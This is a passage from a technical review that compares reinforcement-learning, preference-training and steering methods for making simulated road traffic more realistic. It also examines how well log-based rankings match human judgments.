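CRAFT adds a second network, the evaluator, without changing the simulator's parameters. To train the evaluator, Wang and colleagues took 15,000 logged scenes and had a CAT-K model generate 32 rollouts of each. A program labelled every agent at every step as acceptable or not, using six rules that cover collisions and hazardous conflicts, stopping for no reason, traffic-light violations, leaving the road, driving the wrong way, and jittering back and forth. About 13% of the labels were negative. Collisions accounted for 38% of these and unexplained stops for 27%.

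The evaluator gives each agent a score between 0 and 1 at each step. It learns from three kinds of supervision:

- For single steps, its score should match the program's label.
- Within a rollout, an agent's score before a failure should be at least 0.5 higher than its score during the failure.
- Between rollouts of the same scene, the agent that behaves acceptably at a given step should outscore the same agent misbehaving at that step in another rollout. This part uses the Bradley-Terry model.

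Wang and colleagues measured what each part contributes by steering the CAT-K model with different versions of the evaluator.

| Training of the evaluator | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with a traffic-rule violation |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 15.7% | 36.5% |
| Logged data, single steps | 19.9% | 38.7% |
| Rollouts, single steps | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| Rollouts, single steps and within rollouts | 14.4% | 32.8% |
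| Rollouts, single steps and between rollouts | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Rollouts, all three | 10.8% | 26.6% |

An evaluator trained on logged data made the simulator worse, probably because logs contain few of the failures the evaluator has to recognise. Labels for single steps barely helped on their own. Most of the improvement came from comparing behaviour, as in DPA-OMF, but here each comparison covers one agent at one step or over a short stretch. This avoids much of the credit assignment problem caused by giving a whole scene one label.

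### One step ahead

At run time, the simulator proposes its 32 most probable tokens for each agent. The program builds the scene that would follow half a second later, and the evaluator scores each agent in it. If candidate $a_k$ has probability $P(a_k)$ and score $R_k$, its new probability is

$$
P'(a_k) = \frac{P(a_k)\,e^{\beta R_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(a_j)\,e^{\beta R_j}}
$$

The simulator then draws a token from the new probabilities. The reweighting is the same one that DPO builds into a model's parameters, but applied one step at a time. Unlike in DPO, a larger $\beta$ makes the correction stronger.

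Suppose that a car approaching a pedestrian has three candidates, and $\beta$ is 2, the value Wang and colleagues use.

| Candidate | Old probability | Score | Factor $e^{2R}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 60% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 30% |
| Brake | 30% | 0.9 | 6.05 | 61% |
| Swerve | 10% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 9% |

Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the evaluator can increase one candidate's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most about 7.4. It can't rule out an action, and over 16 steps an action with a small probability can still occur.

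Ten agents with 32 candidates each have about $10^{15}$ combinations, too many to test. The program instead builds 32 scenes per step, each containing one candidate for every agent, so it tests each candidate against only one set of movements by the neighbouring agents. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because road users can't change their motion much in half a second. This simplification is less reliable when two agents are already so close that a difference of half a metre determines whether they touch.

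### Fewer violations, less variety

Steering CAT-K with CRAFT reduced scenes with a collision by 31.2% and scenes with a traffic violation by 27%. For SMART, the reductions were 21% and 33.2%. The paper's abstract pairs the 31.2% and 33.2% figures, which come from different models. The reductions are large, but the rules used for testing overlap with the rules that trained the evaluator.

The realism score fell sharply. The table shows it beside minADE and ADE, with ADE here averaged over all 32 rollouts. The results in the last two rows come from using the six rules directly, without the evaluator.

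| Method | Scenes with a collision | Realism score | ADE | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | 15.7% | 0.7647 | 3.881 | 1.985 |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 10.8% | 0.7189 | 3.549 | 3.343 |
| Rules applied at every step | 15.5% | 0.7611 | 3.885 | 2.373 |
| Best 32 of 64 finished rollouts, by the rules | 12.8% | 0.7663 | 3.876 | 1.952 |

Wang and colleagues argue that CRAFT loses realism score for correcting behaviour that looks normal when compared with the log. In their example, a logged car slows down, probably for something the sensors missed, and disappears from the recording after four seconds. CAT-K copies the slowing and stops in the middle of an empty road, while CRAFT keeps driving. CAT-K scores 0.612 in this scene and CRAFT scores 0.510.

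The distances suggest a different cause, though this explanation may fit that scene. CRAFT's rollouts are closer to the log on average than CAT-K's, but the gap between the average rollout and the closest one shrank from 1.9 metres to 0.2. The 32 guided rollouts therefore seem to be nearly alike, and the realism score penalises a lack of variety. A developer who runs many randomised trials would also learn less from traffic that does almost the same thing each time.

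Choosing the best half of 64 finished rollouts avoided this loss. It removed more than half as many collisions as CRAFT did, and realism rose slightly. But this selection is possible only after the rollouts end, so in a test of driving software it would mean discarding finished trials, possibly including those in which the software caused the crash.

Making the correction too strong also increases collisions. With $\beta$ at 5, 14.3% of scenes had a collision, and with $\beta$ at 20, 31.1% did, twice the share without the evaluator. The evaluator judges about 85% of steps correctly, and a large $\beta$ lets its mistakes override the simulator's own probabilities. This over-optimisation occurs without any training of the simulator.

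### Training the simulator or steering it

| | CAT-K | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's parameters | Change | Stay fixed |
| Source of the preference | Distance from each agent's logged position | Six hand-written rules |
| Work beforehand | About 25 hours on eight A100s | Labelling 480,000 rollouts and training an evaluator |
| Time in use | Same as before | 76.75 ms, up from 2.15 ms |

CRAFT makes the simulator about 36 times slower. If the times refer to one half-second step, it still runs faster than real time on a single graphics card, but every simulation requires the extra computation, whereas a developer runs CAT-K only once. Applying the six rules directly at every step was even slower, at 492 milliseconds, and hardly reduced collisions, since a rule usually detects a violation only after it has happened. The evaluator flagged 49% of abnormal behaviours at least one second in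 advance.

CRAFT suits a developer who can't retrain the simulator or wants to change the strength of the correction between tests. Its rules also let the developer target a particular fault, which CAT-K's measure, distance from the log, doesn't allow. But none of the six rules covers courtesy, or right of way where there are no traffic lights, so a car can pass them all while making a cyclist wait when it should have yielded.

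The methods also differ in what they can do when the simulator's most probable tokens are all poor. In one scene at a T-junction, a car slowed down unnecessarily with both CAT-K and CRAFT because the tokens for completing the turn weren't among the 32 most probable. The evaluator could only choose the least bad of those 32. CAT-K takes its labels from the full list of tokens, so further training could in principle make the turn more probable if a log shows someone making it.

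## Reinforcement learning with the realism score as reward

Researchers judge traffic models by the realism score, so an obvious idea is to train on it. Ordinary training can't do this because the score comes from counting events in finished rollouts, and those counts can't be used to calculate how a small change to the network would change the score. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score.

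### Learning from a number

The model generates rollouts, a program gives each a reward, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better rollouts. This is policy-gradient training. For a scene $c$, the direction that increases the expected reward fastest is

$$
\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(\xi)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\xi\mid c)\Big]
$$

Here $r(\xi)$ is the reward of rollout $\xi$, and $b$ is a baseline that separates good rollouts from bad ones. Suppose a car waits for a pedestrian in a rollout with a reward of 0.80 and squeezes past in one with a reward of 0.74. With a baseline of 0.77, the first counts as +0.03 and the second as −0.03, so training makes waiting more likely and squeezing past less likely. Without a baseline, both rewards are positive, and each update raises the probability of whichever rollout the model sampled.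 The errors cancel over many samples, but training is much noisier.

Unlike DPA-OMF, policy-gradient methods usually sample new rollouts throughout training. If an update removes one fault but introduces another, the new fault soon appears in the rollouts and lowers their reward.

Most versions also subtract a KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, so that the model doesn't lose what it learned from the logs. This is the same penalty as in the objective from which DPO is derived.

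### Rewarding closeness to the log

An early version for simulated traffic used a simpler reward than the realism score. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, gave agent $i$ at step $t$ the reward

$$
r_{t}^{i} = -\lVert x_{t}^{i}-x_{t}^{i,*}\rVert - \lambda\, C_{t}^{i}
$$

The first term is the distance in metres between the agent's position and its logged position. $C_t^i$ is 1 if the agent overlaps with another road user and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a collision. Each token's reward is the sum of its agent's rewards from that step onwards, with later rewards weighted less. An agent is therefore not penalized for a crash elsewhere in the scene, unlike in DPA-OMF. Peng and colleagues used no KL penalty.

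They applied this to two MotionLM models, one with one million parameters and the other with ten million. The scores follow the December 2023 rules, under which copies of the recorded driving score 0.722.

| Model | Realism score | Collision | Road departure | Angular speed | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, imitation only | 0.490 | 0.544 | 0.525 | 0.504 | 3.177 |
| 1 million, reinforcement learning only | 0.320 | 0.239 | 0.164 | 0.487 | 6.918 |
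| 1 million, both | 0.597 | 0.863 | 0.804 | 0.451 | 1.867 |
| 10 million, imitation only | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.502 | 2.274 |
| 10 million, both | 0.608 | 0.877 | 0.825 | 0.455 | 1.706 |

The small model with the extra training scored higher than the large model without it. Both models' turning became somewhat less realistic after the training. The reward is based on positions and ignores headings, so an agent could follow the logged path with unnatural steering without lowering its reward.

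Most of the improvement in collisions came from the distance term. With no collision penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the small model's collision score rose from 0.544 to 0.834. The best penalty tested, $\lambda = 2$, raised it only to 0.863, and $\lambda = 10$ gave 0.831. Peng and colleagues suggest that distance gives the model information at every step, while collisions are rare and noisy. The imitation models had drifted far from the log, and training them to stay closer to it also removed many crashes.

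Ahmadi and colleagues object to using distance from the log as a reward once a rollout has departed from it. If a simulated car is in danger, abruptly returning to its recorded path may not be the most realistic move. Their experiments support this for a stronger model, SMART. When they trained it on a mixture of distance, collision and off-road penalties, its realism score went from 0.7804 to 0.7803.

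### A fixed pass mark

SMART-R1, by Pei and colleagues, uses the realism score as the reward. It subtracts a fixed threshold of 0.77, about the model's average score before this stage, so a score of 0.79 counts as +0.02 and 0.74 as −0.03. The KL weight $\beta$ is 0.04.

To estimate the KL divergence from a single sampled token, a common formula uses the ratio $x=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ of the token's probabilities under the two models:

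$$
\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = x - \log x - 1
$$

This is zero when the models agree and positive otherwise, and on average it equals the divergence. Pei and colleagues print the ratio inside the logarithm upside down, so their formula averages to minus the divergence and would reward the model for drifting away from its reference. This is almost certainly a misprint, since they report that a large $\beta$ keeps the model too close to its reference.

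Reinforcement learning comes between two rounds of CAT-K fine-tuning, each lasting 16 passes through the data. Pei and colleagues took this order from DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose developers alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The second round of CAT-K is meant to restore whatever the model learned from the logs but lost during reinforcement learning.

The alternatives were compared on 2% of the validation scenes. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict the expected reward and limits the size of each update. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several outputs for the same scene, subtracts their average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards.

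| Training after imitation | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7725 | 1.434 |
| CAT-K | 0.7734 | 1.398 |
| CAT-K twice | 0.7730 | 1.419 |
| CAT-K, then PPO | 0.7611 | 1.513 |
| CAT-K, then DPO | 0.7682 | 1.547 |
| CAT-K, then GRPO | 0.7701 | 1.455 |
| CAT-K, then fixed threshold | 0.7740 | 1.422 |
| CAT-K, fixed threshold, CAT-K | 0.7746 | 1.419 |

The three standard methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, all made the model worse. Pei and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its second network, which is hard to train. They argue that GRPO and DPO compare sampled rollouts with each other, so they can favour a poor rollout because the others were worse.

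A fixed threshold doesn't account for differences in difficulty between scenes. In an easy scene where the model usually scores 0.90, results of 0.91 and 0.89 both pass, so training reinforces both. In a hard scene with results of 0.62 and 0.60, both fail, so training discourages both. GRPO would favour the better result in each scene, but it divides by the spread of the scores, which exaggerates trivial differences. With two results per scene, 0.91 and 0.89 become +1 and −1, just as 0.95 and 0.55 would. This may be part of why GRPO did badly on a model whose rollouts were already good.

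The gain from the fixed threshold is 0.0006, which is too small to trust on this evidence because the standard error for so few scenes is about 0.002. Pei and colleagues don't report how precise their comparison is. They also compared thresholds and KL weights on the same small sample. A threshold of 0.76 gave 0.7735 and one of 0.78 gave 0.7727, so a shift of 0.01 in either direction removed most or all of the gain.

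The test set, with almost 45,000 scenes, provides better evidence. SMART scored 0.7814 there after imitation, 0.7846 after CAT-K and 0.7858 as SMART-R1. CAT-K, which never uses the realism score, therefore raised that score more than twice as much as the reinforcement stage did. About 60% of SMART-R1's advantage over CAT-K comes from the road-departure term, which rose from 0.9524 to 0.9554. The collision term rose only from 0.9702 to 0.9709.

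### What DPO's failure means for DPA-OMF

The DPO result matters for DPA-OMF because the two methods use nearly the same loss. Realism fell by 0.0052, about two and a half standard errors, so the drop is probably real. It shows that training on preference pairs can damage a good traffic model, even one that is already well adjusted to its own rollouts.

A poor way of ranking pairs could explain the whole drop that Pei and colleagues report, so their result doesn't show that DPA-OMF's pairs would have caused the same drop. Pei and colleagues don't describe how they built their pairs or how many they used. The realism score applies to a set of rollouts, so ranking two individual rollouts by it would need a further rule. In Tian and Goel's experiments, which used the same loss and starting model for both rankings, pairs ranked by preference distance raised realism by 0.018, while pairs ranked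 by ADE lowered it by 0.007.

The starting models also differ. Tian and Goel corrected a one-million-parameter model that still had large faults, whereas Pei and colleagues started from a seven-million-parameter SMART already fine-tuned with CAT-K. When most rollouts are acceptable, the best and worst quarters differ less, so more of the rankings depend on chance or trivial differences. DPA-OMF might therefore fail on the stronger model, but nobody has reported trying it.

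The settings of the comparison may also have affected its outcome. Pei and colleagues tuned the threshold and KL weight of their own method but report no such search for the other three. Ahmadi and colleagues got a better result with a reward that, like GRPO's, compares each rollout with others from the same scene. It raised the realism of their SMART model from 0.7804 to 0.7821. They didn't divide by the spread and hadn't applied CAT-K first, so the two results don't contradict each other, but theirs shows that relative comparisons can work.

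### One score for 32 rollouts

The realism score is an awkward reward because it is a single number computed from 32 rollouts. If a car hits a pedestrian in one rollout, the score falls slightly, and the 31 harmless rollouts get the same reward as the one with the crash. Scoring smaller groups, such as four rollouts at a time, would produce more scores from the same simulations, but each would be noisier because it would be based on less data.

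RLFTSim, by Ahmadi and colleagues, works out how much each rollout contributes. The program leaves out one rollout at a time and scores the others. If $S_{-i}$ is the realism score of all $N$ rollouts except rollout $i$, the reward is

$$
R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{-j} - S_{-i}
$$

A rollout's reward is negative when the other rollouts in its group do better without it. The rewards in a group always add up to zero, so no separate baseline is necessary.

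Suppose there are three rollouts with one agent, and collision is the only feature scored. The log contains no collision, so the score is the share of rollouts without one. For simplicity, this example and the next leave out the 0.1 that the scoring program adds to each bin.

| Rollout | Collision | Score of the other two | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.5 | 0.67 − 0.5 = +0.17 |
| B | No | 0.5 | 0.67 − 0.5 = +0.17 |
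| C | Yes | 1.0 | 0.67 − 1.0 = −0.33 |

The average of the three scores is 0.67. Training now makes C less likely and the other two more likely, as a developer would want.

Speed gives a stranger result, in which a rollout is rewarded for differing from the others. Suppose the logged car drives slowly past a crossing for half of the steps and fast for the other half. The car drives slowly throughout rollouts A and B, and fast throughout C. A and B together score 0 because neither contains any fast steps. C scores 0.5 with either of them because half of the pooled speeds are slow and half are fast. The average over the three pairs is 0.33, so A and B each get −0.17 and C gets +0.33.

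The reward therefore goes to C, the only rollout in which the car takes the crossing at speed. The realism score pools speeds without regard to where they occurred, and C supplies speeds that the other rollouts lack. This is useful when C represents a real alternative, such as a driver who goes first where others wait, because the reward then preserves variety. But training on the score can also reinforce behaviour that no recorded driver showed, as long as it supplies values missing from the pooled totals.

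### Lower variance, or just smaller rewards

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that their reward gives, on average, the correct gradient of the realism score computed from $N-1$ rollouts. They note that the difference between $N-1$ and $N$ is negligible when $N$ is large, but they train with four rollouts per scene. The model is therefore trained to raise a score computed from three rollouts, while the competition uses 32. A behaviour that the model shows 10% of the time is missing from 73% of groups of three but only 3% of groups of 32, so training rarely rewards such behaviour for adding variety.

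They also compare the variance of their reward with that of a simpler one, which scores each rollout by itself and subtracts the average score of the others. For rollouts with $T$ steps, the variances shrink in proportion to

$$
\text{leave-one-out: } \frac{1}{N^2T}, \qquad \text{single rollouts: } \frac{1}{T}
$$

Adding rollouts thus makes the leave-one-out reward much steadier but doesn't help the simpler reward. The proof treats the time steps as independent, even though a car's speed at one step is close to its speed a tenth of a second later. Measurements on the SMART model still follow the predicted $1/N^2$ curve.

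Part of this advantage comes from the size of the rewards. In the collision example, the simpler method would give A and B +0.5 each and C −1, three times the leave-one-out rewards. For a feature like this, the leave-one-out reward always equals the simpler reward divided by $N$, so its variance is $N^2$ times smaller, but it pushes the model in the same direction. The two methods differ in more than scale for features such as speed, where A, B and C would each score 0 by themselves and the simpler method would provide no training signal.

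Comparing trained models is therefore more informative than examining the variance. The first two columns of results below cover the full validation set, and the last two cover a fifth of it.

| Reward used for extra training | Realism score | minADE | Agents that collide | Agents that leave the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.7804 | 1.302 | 5.67% | 15.14% |
| Realism, leave-one-out | 0.7830 | 1.315 | 4.53% | 14.71% |
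| Realism of single rollouts | 0.7821 | 1.323 | Not reported | Not reported |
| minADE | 0.7801 | 1.320 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Collisions, road departures and ADE | 0.7803 | 1.331 | 4.93% | 14.73% |
| Collisions and road departures | 0.7786 | 1.346 | 4.51% | 13.95% |

Each realism score has a standard error of about 0.0003. In a scene-by-scene comparison by Ahmadi and colleagues, the model trained with the leave-one-out reward scored significantly higher than every other model, including the one trained with a reward based on single rollouts. The improvement of 0.0026 is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

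Training on the realism score reduced collisions almost as much as training on collision and off-road penalties did, without the loss of realism that came with the penalties. Collisions make up a quarter of the score, so some reduction was to be expected. Agents trained on the penalties left the road less often, but this can lower the score in scenes where the recorded road users were off the mapped road.

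Every reward made minADE worse, including the reward based on minADE itself, which raised it from 1.302 to 1.320. Imitation had already trained the model to reproduce the logged movements, and training it toward anything else seems to reduce that accuracy slightly.

Like SMART-R1, RLFTSim includes a KL penalty, but it adjusts the penalty's weight during training. A controller raises the weight when the KL divergence exceeds a target of 0.01 and lowers it when the divergence is below the target. One pass through the training scenes was enough, as realism on the smaller sample peaked at 0.7818 after half a pass and had slipped to 0.7811 after one and a half.

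RLFTSim helps weaker models more. A SMART model with only one pass of imitation training went from 0.7507 to 0.7642 at its best, and TrafficBots V1.5, a simulator that doesn't use tokens, rose from 0.7174 to 0.7231. For the fully trained SMART model, the advantage over CAT-K was slight. When Ahmadi and colleagues trained both from the same starting point, CAT-K peaked at 0.7810, 0.0008 below RLFTSim. RLFTSim did better on interaction but worse on keeping to the road.

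### Why 0.7867 doesn't beat 0.7858

RLFTSim's published test score is 0.7867 and SMART-R1's is 0.7858, but only RLFTSim's assumes a perfect 1 for red-light violations. The same assumption would add

$$
0.05\times(1-0.9817)\approx 0.0009
$$

to SMART-R1. The same calculation reproduces the scores that Ahmadi and colleagues list for two other models, CAT-K and TrajTok, a method that won a high place in 2025 with a new list of tokens.

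| Model | Score with measured red-light value | Red-light value | Score with red-light value set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | 0.7846 | 0.9805 | 0.7856 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.9829 | 0.7861 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.9817 | 0.7867 |
| RLFTSim | Not reported | Not reported | 0.7867 |

On the same terms, the two methods have the same score to four decimal places. Pei and colleagues' table includes an earlier RLFTSim entry with a measured score of 0.7844. Setting that entry's red-light value to 1 gives about 0.7854, so the later version has improved, but the later version's measured score isn't available. Neither result supports a claim that one way of turning the realism score into a reward is better than the other.

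### When the test becomes the target

Both teams report results on scenes the model didn't see in training, but the realism score is still less informative about a model trained to maximise it. CAT-K's higher score is evidence of better driving partly because CAT-K doesn't use the score in training. A model trained on the score may have become more realistic, or it may have learned to exploit what the score leaves out, as with the car in the example that takes the crossing fast.

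The score also has a flaw that matters more once a model trains on it. The way to score highest isn't to match human behaviour exactly. Suppose 90% of drivers wait at some kind of crossing and 10% go first, and a feature records only which they did. If each scene has one scored agent, a simulator that also waits 90% of the time averages

$$
0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82
$$

on this feature, while a simulator that always waits averages about 0.90. This happens because the program computes a probability for each scene and then takes an ordinary average over scenes, which doesn't punish a simulator heavily for ruling out something that people sometimes do. The effect is much weaker in busy scenes. With eight scored agents who choose independently, the highest average comes from waiting about 92.5% of the time. Even so, reinforcement learning on this score gives the model a reason to drop rare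 behaviour, including some that a developer might want to test against.

The published results show only a faint sign of reduced variety among rollouts. On Ahmadi and colleagues' smaller sample, the average distance of all rollouts from the log fell from 2.59 to 2.55 metres, while the distance of the closest one rose from 1.30 to 1.31. This could happen if the rollouts had become slightly more alike, but the changes are tiny. SMART-R1 shows no such loss, since its minADE on the test set was 1.289, lower than CAT-K's 1.307. However, its final round of CAT-K may have restored some variety.

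It is also unclear how much the models can still improve. On Ahmadi and colleagues' smaller sample, copies of the log score 0.829. RLFTSim raised the model's score from 0.777 to 0.782, closing about 9% of the gap. This improvement is nearly twice the one on the full validation set, and they don't explain the difference. Since even a perfect simulator would score below the copies, the models may be closer to the practical limit than they are to 0.829.

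Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a stand-in for realism and that its levelling off "may partly reflect inadequacies in the metric itself". If so, models could still have faults that people notice even though the score has almost stopped rising.

Peng and colleagues tested whether simulated traffic helps a developer choose between versions of driving software, a check that doesn't rely on the realism score. They built 64 simple planners of varying quality, ran each in simulated traffic, and compared the resulting ranking with one from replayed traffic. After reinforcement learning, the rank correlation rose from 0.845 to 0.866 for the ten-million-parameter model but only from 0.859 to 0.865 for the smaller model, although the smaller model's realism score had improved more. A large gain in realism can therefore make little difference to a developer's decision. The test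 is limited because replayed traffic doesn't react to the planner, and a model rewarded for staying near the log should agree with replay more often anyway.

### Self-play held close to human driving

The methods above begin with imitation and add a reward, whereas other researchers begin with the reward and use recordings only to keep the driving human-like. In self-play, agents practise alongside copies of themselves, usually with a reward for reaching a destination and penalties for crashing. This reward does not make them follow human conventions, so they may speed, swerve or squeeze through narrow gaps whenever this gets them to the destination without a crash.

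Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, countered this by keeping the self-play agents close to recorded driving. A slow simulator limited their training to 140 million steps in 200 scenes, according to the 2026 follow-up, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. The follow-up used 20 billion steps. Its agents get +1 for reaching their destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with a KL penalty that pulls them towards a small imitation model trained on as little as 30 minutes of driving.

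Without the penalty, the agents scored 0.680 for realism. Thirty minutes of human data raised this to 0.725, and more data didn't help. When one agent drove among replayed road users, the rate of collisions it caused fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for a SMART model trained with CAT-K on the whole dataset. The crashes also became less severe, and the share with a change of speed above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. In the published videos, the agents keep a greater distance from the car ahead, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions, although no one wrote rules for these behaviours. However, the agents receive their logged destination, which a competition entry wouldn't have, so their realism score isn't directly comparable with SMART's.

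*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small imitation model with a full CAT-K simulator. At every step, each agent receives an additional reward equal to the logarithm of the probability the simulator assigns to its action. Before weighting, an action with a probability of 50% adds −0.69 and one with 1% adds −4.6. Rewarding each agent separately at every step avoids having to divide one score among a whole scene. The simulator can also score actions in situations that were never recorded, which comparison with a driving log cannot do.

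This raised realism to 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for an earlier method that keeps agents close to human data. The CAT-K simulator scored 0.766. Chang and colleagues controlled only the vehicles in this test, while pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths. Their policy has about 65,000 parameters and simulates 212 scenes per second, compared with 22.5 for CAT-K, so a developer might accept the lower realism for large test runs. But everything the policy learns about human driving comes from the CAT-K model, including any errors in that model.

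*RIFT* fine-tunes a planner trained by imitation without the KL penalty. Fine-tuning takes place in CARLA, where the planner controls only the vehicle most likely to interact with the car under test. The planner proposes many paths, a user-defined reward scores them all, and training changes only the part of the network that ranks them. Because the part that generates the paths is frozen, they should remain plausible even if the user asks for an aggressive driver. A KL penalty would pull such a driver back towards average behaviour.

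Removing the penalty can make training unstable. If the new model makes a bad path 20 times as likely as before, a reward of −1 becomes −20 and causes a huge update. RIFT therefore caps the effect of bad paths, for example at −3. The cap limits how far a single update can move the model, but the method doesn't keep the model near recorded driving over many updates, so realism depends on the frozen part of the network and on how well the user chose the reward.

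## Whether log-based rankings match what people prefer

DPA-OMF replaces human judges with a distance from the log. Neither Tian and Goel nor any of the later work discussed here reports testing this directly by showing people pairs of rollouts and counting how often they choose the one nearer the log. Tian and Goel check the preference distance only against the realism score, which uses the same features. They concede that its relationship to human preference is "not strictly monotonic", so people may sometimes prefer the rollout farther from the log. The available evidence on what people prefer comes from studies that asked them about driving for other reasons.

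### Five people and 500 pairs

Tian and Goel had five people rank 500 pairs of simulated scenes by realism, but they used the rankings only to measure how long ranking takes.

| Agents in the scene | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per ranking | 0.7 s | 4.9 s | 9.8 s | 29.4 s | 42.1 s |

The DPA-OMF paper estimates that one person would need 633 days to rank all 7.8 million pairs in its training data. It doesn't give the time per pair, but at seven seconds each, the ranking would take 631 days of nonstop work, so the estimate seems to assume that the person works around the clock. At eight hours a day, it would take about 1,900 days, or more than seven years of weekdays.

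Seven seconds is also a low estimate for this dataset, because it corresponds to a scene with about 14 agents, and 46% of the scenes in the Waymo dataset contain more than 32. At the 29.4 seconds measured for 40 agents, the ranking would take about 2,650 days without rest.

Even the measured times look short. If the rollouts lasted the usual eight seconds, nobody could have watched two of them at normal speed in 0.7 seconds. The participants may have judged still drawings or sped-up playback, or the clock may have started after they finished watching. Tian and Goel don't say which. This affects what the rankings can measure, because a still drawing of two crossing paths doesn't show whether the car and the pedestrian reached the crossing point together.

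The estimate supports the claim that having people label every pair DPA-OMF uses would be expensive, though 50 people could do it in about 38 working days. It doesn't show that a developer needs that many human labels.

The 500 existing rankings would have been enough for a first test of the preference distance. If people had agreed with it on 60% of the pairs, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points, so the agreement would have been clearly better than guessing. Having several people rank the same pairs would also show how often people agree with each other, which limits how well any automatic ranking can match their preferences.

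*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) describes a small survey of this kind for another automatic ranking. Twenty-one people compared two videos of possible paths in each of seven scenarios. They watched the same simplified overhead view that the ranking program uses, so details visible only on camera couldn't cause them to disagree with it. A similar survey for DPA-OMF would need many more scenes, including some with dozens of agents.

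### Training a simulator on people's choices

Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, trained traffic models on human judgements. Their method, TrafficRLHF, used 500 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of driving logs from two cities. A simulator called CTG generated five rollouts of each scene. People watched videos of the rollouts and chose the most realistic one, or said that none was realistic. Anyone with driving experience could do this after a short introduction. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

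A chosen rollout was paired as the winner with each of the other four. If people rejected all five, the log became the winner. These rules give at most 2,500 pairs, about 3,000 times fewer than DPA-OMF uses. They also mean the log could win without anyone comparing it with a rollout. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so their data can't show how often people prefer the log.

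Cao and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward network to predict these choices. As the training set grew, the network's accuracy on 100 held-out scenes quickly levelled off but varied more between runs. They suspected overfitting, so they used a network trained on only 200 scenes. They then fine-tuned CTG and two other simulators, BITS and TrafficGen, with reinforcement learning. The training objective combined the reward with each simulator's original loss, to avoid increasing the reward at the expense of everything else.

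They tested the simulators in 100 other scenes. "Failures" are agents that collide or leave the road. "Deviation" measures how much the agents' acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) differ from those in the logs, and lower is better.

| Simulator | Failures before | Failures after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 27.1% | 5.4% | 0.569 | 0.376 |
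| BITS | 31.4% | 23% | 1.220 | 0.83 |
| TrafficGen | 39% | 22% | 1.683 | 1.173 |

The paper's claim that failures drop by "up to 80%" comes from the fall from 27.1% to 5.4%. CTG lets a user steer its rollouts towards a goal, which in this case was to avoid collisions. When the goal was to keep to a speed limit, failures fell by only 8%, from 16.5% to 15.2%. When the goal was to reach a destination, failures fell by 12%, but the deviation rose from 0.564 to 0.734. Cao and colleagues suggest that the steering may overpower what the model learned from the reward.

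Human choices among one simulator's rollouts also helped improve another simulator. TrafficGen's failures fell to 22% with a reward network trained on people's choices among CTG's rollouts, and to 18% with one trained on their judgments of TrafficGen's own rollouts. They fell to 12% when the reward network was trained on the choices about CTG but built from TrafficGen's encoder.

These results give log-based ranking some indirect support, because training on what people considered realistic also brought the agents' acceleration closer to the logs in most of the tests. But these simulators had gross faults, and more than a quarter of the agents in the table above failed. Distance from the log can easily match people's judgments of rollouts that bad and still differ from their judgment of a car that passes a pedestrian slightly too closely.

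Cao and colleagues also did not ask people to judge the fine-tuned simulators. They used the reward network's score as a measure of human preference, but training optimised that score directly, so it would improve even if the model had learned behaviour that the network scores too highly and people dislike.

### Do raters favour the logged path?

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It pairs the path a trained human driver took with an alternative from a fixed list of paths, using scenes chosen because a widely used rule-based score, EPDMS, seemed likely to misjudge the human driver. The paper's main author then picked the better path in 1,166 test pairs, with the two paths in random order.

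In some pairs, one path kept to the lane better and the other made more progress. For example, the logged driver might move partly out of the lane to get past a stopped vehicle, while the alternative stays in the lane and makes less progress. The annotator preferred the logged path in 608 of 663 such pairs (91.7%). In the other pairs, the alternative made more progress than the human driver and did equally well on the other rules. The annotator preferred the logged path in only 304 of these 503 pairs (60.4%).

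Overall, the annotator preferred the logged path in 78.2% of the pairs. Song and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to predict the annotator's choices. It was right 76.0% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always chosen the logged path. EPDMS agreed with the annotator in only 41.4% of pairs, but the scenes were chosen to expose its weaknesses, so this isn't a fair estimate of its usual accuracy.

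This is good evidence that a log is a useful standard for judging an alternative path, but one annotator can't represent drivers in general. Song and colleagues didn't measure whether other people would agree, and they discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. Some doubtful pairs remained, and *DriveJudge* (2026) removed a substantial number from the dataset because neither path was clearly better. In one of them, the car either crept forwards or stayed still. Forcing a choice in such cases adds noise to the labels.

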